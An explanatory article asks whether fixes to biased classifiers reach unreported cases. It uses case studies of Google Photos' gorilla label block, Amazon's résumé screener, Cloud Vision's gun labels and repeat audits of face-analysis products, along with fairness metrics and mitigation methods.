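# Post-hoc fixes for biased classifiers: do they reach the cases nobody reported?

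## What a fix changes in a biased classifier

A classifier is a computer program that assigns inputs such as photographs, résumés or patient records to categories, or gives them a score. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. A classifier is biased if it works worse for one group of people than for another, or puts a group at a disadvantage that the task doesn't justify. Users, journalists and researchers have found such failures in many products, and the makers usually change something in response. Examples of these failures include a photo service that gave Black people an insulting label and a hiring tool that marked down women's résumés.

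A fix is any change that a maker introduces because somebody found a biased failure, whether or not it involves retraining the model. A flagged case is a failure, group or task that somebody noticed and that prompted the fix. An unflagged case is a failure, group, task or setting that played no part in prompting or building the fix. A fix generalises if it also reduces bias on unflagged cases. Whether fixes generalise matters because complaints cover only a small part of what a classifier does. A woman can report a wrong label on her own photograph, but she never sees the labels on everybody else's. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a program scored the application.

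### Learning from examples and counting errors

Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect past cases and attach to each a training label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict, such as "smiling" or "not smiling", or "repaid" or "defaulted". A learning procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model, in many small steps, to reduce the average of J(f(x), y) over all training examples, where f is the model, x is an input, y is its training label and J is a penalty for a wrong prediction. A group that supplies 5% of the examples carries only about 5% of the weight in that average, so a model can do badly on the group without raising the average much. The penalty also measures the prediction's distance from the label, whatever the label records.

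*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers usually divide their data. They use training data to build the model and validation data to compare versions of it, and they should not touch the test data until the model is final. The finished model often produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision.

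Suppose a classifier flags insurance claimants for a fraud check. (A "flagged case", by contrast, is a failure that somebody noticed.) Each claimant falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the classifier flags them and whether it should. The numbers are invented and describe 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom the classifier should flag.

| | The system should flag the person | The system should not flag the person |
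|---|---|---|
| The system flags the person | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
| The system does not flag the person | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of people the system flags among those it should not flag, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, here 90 of 170, or 53%. Both rates count the same 90 mistakes, so a company and its critics can truthfully quote different figures. The false negative rate is the share of people the system misses among those it should flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The overall error rate is 11%, so accuracy is 89%.

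An audit is a systematic test that computes such figures separately for different groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

### Where bias enters

Training data sometimes contain too few examples of a group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that a classifier trained on ImageNet is worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom when the photograph comes from Pakistan or India.

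In other cases the group has plenty of examples, but the labels are the problem. If managers underrated women for years and their ratings are used as training labels, a model that predicts those ratings accurately will underrate women too. Or the label may be a poor proxy for what it is supposed to measure, as when arrests are used to measure crime, prescriptions to measure pain, or, in one widely discussed health risk score, the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs.

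A classifier can also learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the model can do well by relying on the background and then fail on a landbird in front of a lake. Training supplies pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, and the background is often the easier feature to learn. The data alone cannot expose the problem. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) points out that two causal accounts can fit the same training data equally well and disagree about which feature will stay reliable elsewhere.

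Which fix can work depends on the source of the bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague, whose hiring model rates women as unsuitable, also collects more records of women, but nothing changes. The smile detector had lacked data, whereas the hiring model had learned from human ratings, and the new records contained the same kind of ratings.

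Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, formalize part of this reasoning. They split the gap in error between two groups into three differences. The first arises when the type of model is too simple for one of the groups, and fixing it requires a different type. The second arises when predictions for a group vary a lot with the training sample, and more examples may fix it. The third is a difference in noise, which means the recorded variables predict the outcome less well in one group, and only new variables help. They prove that if the noise differs, no model can close the gap without extra information or a departure from the best available predictions. They take the labels as given, so their analysis does not address the hiring model's problem.

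### What each kind of fix touches

The bluntest fix, an output block, stops a system from giving a certain answer but doesn't change the model. A photo service that blocks an offensive label still computes the same scores for the same pictures. A threshold change also leaves the model as it was, but changes the score needed for a "yes", sometimes setting a different one for each group.

A correction to finished predictions goes further and changes individual answers. One of the eleven methods tested in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) applies to cases close to the threshold, giving favourable decisions to members of the disadvantaged group and unfavourable decisions to members of the other group. Such methods do not deal with the dataset or the training algorithm, according to the survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification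 Decision-Making Systems* (2023). Any fault in either remains, and can resurface wherever someone uses the model without the correction.

Other fixes are applied earlier, to the training data or the training procedure. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews 341 publications on classifiers that work from tables of data. Of these, 123 describe methods that alter the training data, 212 describe methods that alter the training procedure and 56 describe methods that work on the trained model, with some covering more than one type. Developers can delete words or attributes from the data, such as the column that records sex, but the remaining data may contain a proxy. For example, word choice can reveal gender even after every "she" is removed. Developers can also add data by collecting new examples of a group, duplicating old ones or generating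 artificial ones that resemble them.

Reweighting keeps the training examples but makes some count more than others. Say half of past applicants are women and 30% of all applicants are labelled "hire". If sex and label were unrelated, women labelled "hire" would make up 15% of the data. If they make up only 10%, each gets a weight of 15/10, or 1.5, so a mistake on any of them counts 1.5 times as much during training as it would without reweighting.

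A new training label changes what the model predicts, for example from cost to illness. This differs from relabelling, which keeps the old target but changes the recorded answer for selected people. In one popular version, developers change labels only for people near the decision boundary, to limit the loss of accuracy.

### Two hypotheses about what a fix does

The shared-cause hypothesis holds that the same gap in the data or bad label that causes reported failures also causes failures nobody has reported, so fixing the cause would fix them all. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) built a repair method on this idea in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*. They gather a set of failures F, then look in the training data D for a set of examples C whose removal would most raise the probability of correct answers on F, which means maximising log p(F | D without C) −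 log p(F | D). They then erase the influence of C from the model. They consider the repair successful if the model does better on F and on "similar future cases" and performs about as well as before elsewhere. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) offers some recent support from language models, reporting that training a model to counter gender bias also lowered its bias on dimensions absent from the training.

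The spot-fix hypothesis holds that a fix changes only what somebody measured. A developer criticized for a measured bias has an incentive to stop once that measurement improves. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn in *Saving Face* that an audit with a narrow scope lets companies "overfit improvements to the specified tasks". A fix can also be narrow for a technical reason, because real data contain several shortcuts that a classifier can learn and, as Alavi observes, a fix covers only some of them.

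A fix can also cause harm beyond the bias it targets. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that when four methods were applied to ten language models, reducing one kind of bias often made another worse. Reweighting could have this effect because, as Chen, Sarro and colleagues explain, weights chosen to balance the data by race can undo the weights chosen earlier to balance them by sex.

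Neither hypothesis has to hold for every fix. An output block cannot remove a cause of bias inside the model, because it leaves the model unchanged. A better training label might remove one, if the old label was the cause. Knowing what a fix changes therefore rules out some outcomes, but seldom shows how far the benefit extends.

### Five ways to generalise

A fix should at least work on new examples of the same failure, which involve the same group and task but photographs or records that the developers did not use.

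A fix may also affect groups it did not target. Chen, Sarro and colleagues applied their eleven methods to five datasets, fixing one attribute, such as sex, and then measuring fairness on another, such as race. Fairness on the attribute left out of the fix fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average. Subgroups that combine attributes need a separate check, because the gap between two of them can be larger than the gap on either attribute alone. In their example, white men receive favourable decisions 50% of the time, non-white men 40%, white women 30% and non-white women 20%. If the four subgroups are equally large, the gap is 20 points by sex, 10 points by race and 30 points between white men and non-white women.

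A fix may also carry over to other tasks. Microsoft released a new version of its face analysis product after auditors publicly criticised its errors in classifying gender. Raji and colleagues later found a gap of only 0.25 points between the best-served and worst-served subgroups on that task, but a gap of 29.47 points on estimating age. The contrast fits the spot-fix hypothesis, though estimating age is also a much harder task. Without knowing the age gap before the update, we can't tell whether the fix narrowed it.

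A fix may also fail on other populations. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) examines a model that identifies skin conditions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05% on American patients and 12.86% on Colombian patients. Nobody had fixed this model after a complaint, so the result concerns fairness in general, but a fix tested only on American data runs the same risk.

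Finally, a fix for one measure of fairness may not carry over to another, and the maker may have no way to avoid this. Suppose the fraud system also covers a second group of 1,000 people, 300 of whom it ought to flag, with the same false positive rate of 10% and false negative rate of 20% as before. It flags 240 people rightly and 70 wrongly, a false discovery rate of 23%, compared with 53% in the first group. A fix that perfectly equalised the false positive and false negative rates would still leave this difference. Chen, Johansson and Sontag cite the general result that no classifier can be calibrated in every group and also equalise several error rates, unless its predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in all groups. A score is calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs for 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7.

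### Why only untouched cases can decide

Developers build and tune a fix on flagged cases, so both hypotheses predict low error on those cases. The hypotheses make different predictions about unflagged cases.

A hypothetical program rejects passport photographs when it classifies the eyes as closed. Older people with drooping eyelids complain, and a check shows that the program is wrong on 30% of their photographs. The maker adds photographs of people with drooping eyelids to the training data, and the error rate for this group falls to 5%. The program is also wrong on 20% of photographs of people with thick glasses, but none of them has complained. After the fix, the error rate for people with thick glasses is still 20%.

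With 1,000 test photographs from each group, total mistakes fall from 500 to 250. The maker can truthfully say that the fix halved the error rate, from 25% to 12.5%. Worst-group accuracy also rises, from 70% to 80%, although the classifier is no more accurate for people with glasses, who are now the worst-served group. The gap between the two groups grows from 10 points to 15. Only the row for people with glasses, with a 20% error rate before and after, shows that the fix did not generalise to them. If both failures had come from a shared cause, such as the classifier treating any shadow near the eye as a closed lid, and the new photographs had corrected it, that error rate would have fallen too.

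An average improvement can hide a decline in some cases. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models to reduce gender bias and saw overall results improve for most attributes. But all three models became significantly less accurate on questions about physical appearance that gave too little information for a definite answer.

A sound test runs the old and new versions on the same unflagged cases, since otherwise easier photographs could lower the error rate even if the model hadn't improved. It also needs enough cases to detect a change. A measured error rate of 20% is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way with 1,000 photographs, but by about 11 points with 50, so the smaller test could miss a real fall from 20% to 12%.

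Fairness can drop even on new examples of the same kind. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained models on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, using ordinary training and three methods that penalise unfairness. All the models were fairer on the training records than on unseen ones, most clearly when there were few training records. In some cases, a fairness method doubled this gap compared with ordinary training. This is the mildest of the five tests because the unseen records came from the same dataset.

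*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports a more careful check. Users of its tool, AdaVision, had found 30 topics on which a large image classifier failed, and the team retrained the classifier on 20 pictures from each. They then tested it on 50 held-out pictures per repaired topic and on control topics chosen to catch side effects. For example, the original model had often mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so they checked that the retrained model could still recognise consommé. The fixes worked on the held-out pictures and did no harm on the control topics. Showing that a fix generalises beyond the repaired topics would require control topics on which the model failed before the fix, and a drop in error on them afterwards.

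## Case reports: photo labels and résumé screening

Most of what the public knows about fixes to biased classifiers comes from the press. A user posts a screenshot, the company apologises and changes something, and a few years later a reporter may try the product again. Nobody runs the old and new versions on the same unreported cases. But press reports show which kind of fix a company chose, and they sometimes reveal a related failure that the fix left in place.

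### Google Photos, 2015 to 2023

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which identifies what users' pictures show so that they can search for subjects such as "beach". In late June, the software developer Jacky Alciné complained on Twitter that the app had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a word with a long history as a racist insult. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied to him. A news story archived in the AI Incident Database quotes Zunger as saying that such errors can come from obscured faces and from the different contrast processing that different skin tones and lighting require. He added that Google's software had once tagged people of all races as dogs for similar reasons.

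Zunger promised longer-term work on which words the app should be careful about when labeling photos of people, and on recognizing dark-skinned faces. Better recognition might also have corrected mistakes that nobody had reported.

In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former Google employees who had worked on the technology blamed the company for putting too few photographs of Black people in the training data and for asking too few employees to test the feature before its launch. If they are right, the case fits the shared-cause hypothesis, and adding enough photographs should have reduced more than one kind of error. A Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, said that the company had diversified its image datasets. But, as the newspaper observed, users could not judge the result because Google had also put an output block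 on the model.

In *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED tested the block by uploading 40,000 images to the app, many of them of animals. Searches for pandas and poodles worked well. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, but "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" all found the right animals. Capuchin and colobus monkeys also turned up if the user left out the word "monkey". WIRED also uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas from two conservation charities, and found some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had censored "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words.

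WIRED found that Google still allowed some of its other publicly available machine-learning systems to identify gorillas, although Google Lens, its tool for interpreting photographs on a phone, appeared unable to. So Google had the technology to recognise gorillas but chose to block it in particular products.

Five years later the New York Times repeated the test with a much smaller collection, 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. Apple Photos failed in the same way, except that it found a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape by reading the text on it. The only primates either app found were lemurs. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals, and Amazon Photos returned a range of primates in a search for gorillas.

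Two of the words that failed in 2023, "baboon" and "orangutan", had worked in Google Photos in 2018. With so few images, ordinary recognition errors could explain a miss or two, but Marconi said that Google had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Google must therefore have widened the block at some point. The wider block does generalise in a narrow sense, because an app that never shows the label "orangutan" cannot show it on a photograph of a person, even if nobody has reported that mistake. But the block only prevents errors involving the words on its list, and it makes zoo pictures harder for users to find.

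Google explained that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, agreed with removing the gorilla label "at least for a while", because few people need to label a gorilla and a wrong label perpetuates a harmful stereotype. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, guessed that Google's and Apple's software could by then tell primates from people, but that the companies feared another mistake would hurt their reputations. He also asked how anyone could trust the software in other settings while the problem remained unsolved.

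A search for "gorilla" that returns nothing cannot settle whether Ordóñez guessed right. It shows that the block is still on, but the result would be the same whether or not the model confused people with apes. A 2023 test of Google Lens provided a small clue. Lens did not name a gorilla, a chimpanzee, a baboon or an orangutan, but when the reporters showed it the gorilla, it returned photographs of other gorillas as "visual matches". The software could evidently group gorillas together, but the test did not show whether it would also have put a Black person's portrait in that group, which is the question that matters for bias.

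### Photo search in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 44-image test and published the results in 2025 or 2026, and both apps have changed since the last test. Google has added Ask Photos, which uses Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures. Mangalam (2026), in *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*, reported in July that people who had opted in to the new search could switch between it and the old one from the results page. Apple announced in June 2026 that it had rebuilt the search system behind Photos (MacRumors, *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms*, 2026). Apple described the index as more stable and complete, which does not necessarily change the labels its classifier assigns.

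There is weak evidence that some block on primates survives. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, relays complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A blocked word would cause that problem, but so would a poor search engine, and users also complained that the feature could no longer find text inside their images.

Google also seems to block words on other subjects. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that searches for "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana" return nothing in Ask Photos and, according to the user who raised it, nothing in classic search either. Searching for "hemp" brings up the missing pictures. WIRED found a similar problem in 2018, when searching for "capuchin" worked but searching for "monkey" did not. In both cases the classifier had sorted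 the pictures correctly, and the restriction applied only to certain search terms.

### Errors outside the blocked words

If the 2015 failure was caused by too little training on dark-skinned faces, and the only change was to block certain labels, related errors should keep appearing under other labels and in other products. Several reports describe such errors.

One concerns Google's Nest security camera, which used a classifier to decide whether a person on the property was familiar. Years after the Photos incident, the camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests, according to someone who worked at Google at the time and spoke to the New York Times. Google rushed out a fix before customers could use the product. The weakness in the classifiers had apparently come back, but the account suggests that Google had improved its testing, since this time the company caught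 the error before its customers did. The account comes from a single unnamed person, and the camera may have used a different model and different data from the Photos app.

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, described another case in Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. A Berlin lawyer had noticed that his iPhone filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril altered one picture slightly to lighten the skin. The phone filed both versions under "People", but only the darker one under "Animal". Google's Cloud Vision, a labelling service sold to other businesses, labelled the darker version "Mammals" but not the lighter one. In most cases, adding a dark overlay to the skin of other cartoon characters was enough to make Cloud Vision label them as animals instead of humans.

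Apple's block on monkeys and apes was probably in place by then, since an iPhone user had complained in 2019 that the software could not find monkeys. The block would not have stopped the label "Animal", which was not on the list. Comparing two versions of one picture is a better test than a lone complaint, because the subject and the pose stay the same. But Kayser-Bril doesn't say how many characters were tested, the test used drawings rather than photographs, and a white colleague reported that Apple's software had labelled her children "Animal" too. The test shows that skin colour could change the label, but not how often this happened to real people.

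In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), photographer William Damien describes searching an iPhone for "dog" and finding, among pictures of the family's dog, a black-and-white portrait of his late grandmother, a Ghanaian centenarian. He had edited the portrait to bring out her dark skin against a white shirt, and suspected that the high contrast had caused the error. Ten years earlier, at another company, Zunger had named contrast and skin tone as causes and had mentioned people tagged as dogs. Damien noted that the error affected one image in a library where his grandmother appears several times. He had no way to tell Apple that the result was wrong, so an error like this can stay unflagged even when the person it hurts has noticed it.

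### One image against a measured rate

These reports don't show how common the errors were, which can only be learned by running a classifier on thousands of faces and counting. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) did this for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Given a list of possible labels for each face, CLIP chose "animal", "chimpanzee", "gorilla" or "orangutan" for 4.9% of the images (confidence interval 4.6% to 5.4%). People under 20 were the most likely to receive one of these labels. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the number of young people given animal or crime-related labels fell drastically.

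Adding the label "child" gave the model a better option to choose without changing the model itself. This reduced both crime-related and animal mislabelling, because both errors fell most heavily on young people. It did not help adults whom the model had mislabelled.

*DataComp* (2023) repeated the set-up with newer models, which put faces in a non-human class at most 0.1% of the time in any subgroup. A classifier of this type therefore need not make the error often. These were separate models trained on other data, not repaired versions of CLIP, so the lower figure is not evidence that a fix generalised.

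It also helps explain why a company might keep a block on long after its model had improved. Google Photos has more than 1.5 billion monthly users, by Shah's figure. If each of them stored one portrait and the app made this error on 0.1% of the portraits, it would insult 1.5 million people. Mitchell made the same point when she said that "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications". A fall from 4.9% to 0.1% is a great success on average, but it may not be enough to justify bringing the label back if the company fears that someone will post a screenshot of the next error.

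### A thermometer and a video

Google chose a different fix when Cloud Vision labelled a hand-held thermometer a gun. *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* (Kayser-Bril) describes tests from April 2020, when many countries were using such thermometers to check travellers. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer as "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person as "electronic device". In a second test, on 3 April, it labelled a picture of a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as "gun", but labelled the same picture as "monocular" when a salmon-coloured overlay was added to the hand.

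By 6 April the "gun" label was gone. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, apologised and said the company had adjusted the confidence scores so that the service would return firearm labels more accurately. Kayser-Bril later wrote that the service now shows "gun" only when its confidence is very high, which makes the fix a threshold change. This kind of change applies to every picture, so it reaches far more unflagged cases than a block on one word. For example, a drill or a camera that scored just above the old threshold no longer gets the label.

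But if dark skin raises the score, a higher threshold may only move the unfairness to different objects. In an invented example, a thermometer scores 0.55 for "gun" in a light-skinned hand and 0.65 in a dark-skinned one, and a power drill scores 0.75 and 0.85. With a threshold of 0.6, the service wrongly reports a gun in three of the four pictures, and it treats only the thermometer differently depending on skin color. If Google raises the threshold to 0.8, the false alarms drop from three to one, but the remaining one is the drill in the dark-skinned hand, and the service now treats the two drills differently when it had labeled both as guns before.

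Whether skin colour had such an effect in general is in dispute. Frey said that Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several images of her own and thought the case might be an inaccuracy rather than a statistical bias. The overlay test is striking, but it used only one photograph, and a flat patch of colour changes more than the apparent skin tone. Google did not give Kayser-Bril the numbers behind its conclusion. The company could have settled whether there was a bias, and whether the fix removed it, by scoring photographs of a few hundred objects, each held in hands of different colours, before and after the change.

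Facebook went further than a block or a threshold. In September 2021 it apologised because an automatic prompt had asked people who watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) notes that the Daily Mail had uploaded the video on 27 June 2020, more than a year earlier. Facebook's statement, quoted in TheWrap's *Facebook Apologizes for Automated ‘Primates’ Label on Video of Black Men*, says the company disabled "the entire topic recommendation feature" to look for the cause. Turning off a feature ends all its wrong prompts, including the unreported ones, but also all its useful ones. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it provides no information about the classifier behind the prompts, which a company could go on using elsewhere.

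### Amazon's résumé tool

The photo companies mostly changed what their systems were allowed to show, while Amazon edited the models themselves. Dastin (2018) reported the Amazon case for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

In 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the programs on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. It made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The system gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club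 captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon then edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms. Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The edit dealt with only a handful of terms. If every model covered all 50,000 terms, there were 25 million combinations of model and term, and the team could hardly have checked the rest by hand.

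In a much smaller model with invented numbers, "women's" lowers an applicant's rating by one star and "executed" raises it by half a star. "Women's" appears on 20% of women's résumés and none of the men's, while "executed" appears on 20% of women's and 60% of men's. On average, the two terms together lower women's ratings by 0.1 stars and raise men's by 0.3, a gap of 0.4. If the team sets the penalty for "women's" to zero and changes nothing else, "executed" still raises women's ratings by 0.1 stars on average and men's by 0.3, so half the gap remains. If the team instead deletes the word and retrains the model, the new model can put more weight on other terms that tend to appear with "women's", which can restore some of the penalty. Dastin does not say which method Amazon used.

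The verb "executed" comes from the real case. One of the sources said the technology favoured candidates who described themselves with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The bias may have survived the edit and moved to new words, but the article does not establish whether the preference for such verbs came before or after the edit. If the team noticed it afterwards, the preference is a good example of an unflagged failure that persisted after a fix. If the team already knew about it when it made the edit, it was one more flagged case, and the article does not report what the team did about it.

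The end of the project does not prove that the fix failed either. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project, the sources said. Gender bias was only one of its problems. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, and a company would abandon such a tool even if it treated men and women the same. Amazon declined to discuss the technology's challenges. It said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

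Amazon discovered this bias itself, but the public didn't learn of it until October 2018, about three years later and more than a year after the team had broken up. If insiders hadn't talked, the public might never have learned of it, and the same is true of the Nest camera case. Companies have little reason to announce a bias they found and fixed privately, and a successful fix isn't very newsworthy, so news reports are a poor guide to how often fixes succeed.

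Amazon had the models and ten years of résumés, so it could have tested what the edit missed. It could have taken résumés that mentioned neither "women's" nor the two colleges, scored them with the models before and after the edit, and compared men and women with similar qualifications. Any gap that remained after the edit would have been one it did not reach. Amazon published no such comparison, so the evidence on whether neutralising a few words removes a bias comes mainly from experiments on deleting gendered words and from tests of résumé screening by language models.

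## Repeat audits of face analysis products

Nobody outside Amazon could test the edited résumé models, because they ran only inside the company. Face analysis products are easier to check because IBM, Microsoft and others sell access to them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's app send a photograph and get back an answer such as "female". An auditor can open an account, send a set of photographs, count the mistakes, and repeat the test with the same photographs after the company releases a new version.

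A small group of researchers ran three such audits between 2017 and 2019. Together they come close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than random assignment decide who gets a treatment. The treatment here was public criticism of some companies but not others, and at first it covered only one of the products' tasks, telling men from women. If the spot-fix hypothesis is right, the gaps between groups should shrink for the criticised companies on the criticised task and stay large elsewhere.

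### Three companies named in public

Standard collections of face photographs were poorly suited to audits. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of another, so a product could do badly on darker-skinned people and still score well. They built a new set from photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. They divided the faces into four subgroups by sex and by whether the skin was "lighter" or "darker" on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin types.

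In May 2017 the auditors sent the photographs to IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The auditors then warned the companies privately before publishing, as is customary in computer security. They sent them the paper in December 2017 with the companies' names left out, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

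In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap in error rate, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served subgroups.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
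| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | no test | 31.37 |
| Kairos | No | no test | 22.50 |

Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so their gaps are also their error rates for darker-skinned women.

At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. The rate for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, since the old versions had made hardly any mistakes on them. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, and no company closed its gap by getting worse at classifying the group it had served best. IBM and Microsoft cited more varied training data as the remedy, but neither disclosed enough to separate the effect of new data from that of a new algorithm.

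The auditors did not count photographs in which the software found no face. A new version that missed more of the difficult faces would therefore have scored better without classifying anyone more accurately.

### Would the products have improved anyway?

A proper comparison needs error rates from before and after the criticism, both for the companies that received it and for those that did not. The auditors had no earlier figure for the second group because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, so perhaps every company's product was improving at the same rate and Amazon and Kairos had started from a worse position.

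Amazon almost certainly improved more slowly than the companies named in the first audit. If its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 points, the smallest drop among those companies, it would have started at about 49%, almost as bad as tossing a coin. IBM had the smallest proportional improvement of the three and still halved its error rate. If Amazon had done the same, it would have started at about 63%. By the same calculations, Kairos would have started at 40% or 45%, which is bad but possible.

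Amazon and Kairos may have made slower progress for reasons other than the lack of public criticism. The auditors picked Amazon because police forces were using its product and Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to the first audit, so the two may differ from the other three companies in many ways. Kairos's case also shows that criticism of other companies may have little effect. Kairos knew about the first audit and took the problem seriously, but six months after the audit was published, its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. As a small company, it may also have needed longer to rebuild its model.

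Criticism did not guarantee a good fix either. IBM's remaining gap of 16.71 points was closer to that of Kairos than to Microsoft's.

### Fitting the product to the test

The repeat audit used the same photographs, so a company could in principle have tuned its product to them. The auditors replied that they had not given the set to the public or to any company between audits, which rules out tuning on a set obtained from them. But their paper contained everything a company needed to build a copy, and IBM did so. The auditors also acknowledged that a product might do well on the parliamentarians in the set and badly on other faces.

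IBM also ran its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers that its product gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors accepted whichever answer scored higher. Suppose a product misclassifies 17 of 100 photographs. If 30 of its answers fall short of the confidence threshold and 14 of the mistakes are among them, leaving out those 30 gives 3 mistakes in 70, or 4.3%. IBM's figure is a fair description of an app that gives no answer when confidence is low, but an app that always answers would have a much higher error rate.

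A test on different faces came in October 2019. Raji and colleagues collected 20 photographs each of 80 celebrities, 20 from each subgroup. Microsoft's gap in gender classification was 0.25 points, or one photograph out of a subgroup's 400, and its accuracy was 99.94%, or one mistake in 1,600. Microsoft's fix therefore worked on photographs of new people, which is the mildest form of generalising. Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had tested, had a gap of 19.10 points on the same pictures, so they were not too easy to reveal a gap.

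Amazon's result looks like a second run of the experiment. After the 2018 audit named the company, it released a new version, which had a gap of 0.50 points in October 2019. The auditors had measured the earlier gap of 31.37 points on parliamentarians, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the improvement. Still, the pattern matches the first round, with small gaps at the companies that auditors had named and a large one at the company they had not.

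Celebrities are an easy test, though, because their pictures came from an existing collection that developers may have used for training. Microsoft had also released a dataset covering 100,000 celebrities. Twenty people per subgroup is also a small sample, however many pictures there are of each.

These doubts matter because several proposed American laws would have made good results in such audits a condition for approving a product. Raji and colleagues argue against using audits like their own this way.

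### Five tasks, one of them criticised

The celebrity audit also covered four other tasks: estimating age, naming the person, detecting a smile and finding the face in the picture. The table again shows the gap, in points, between the best-served and worst-served subgroups.

| Company | Gender | Age | Name | Smile | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
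| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task auditors had criticised them for, and their largest in age estimation. Both companies' age estimates were worst for darker-skinned women.

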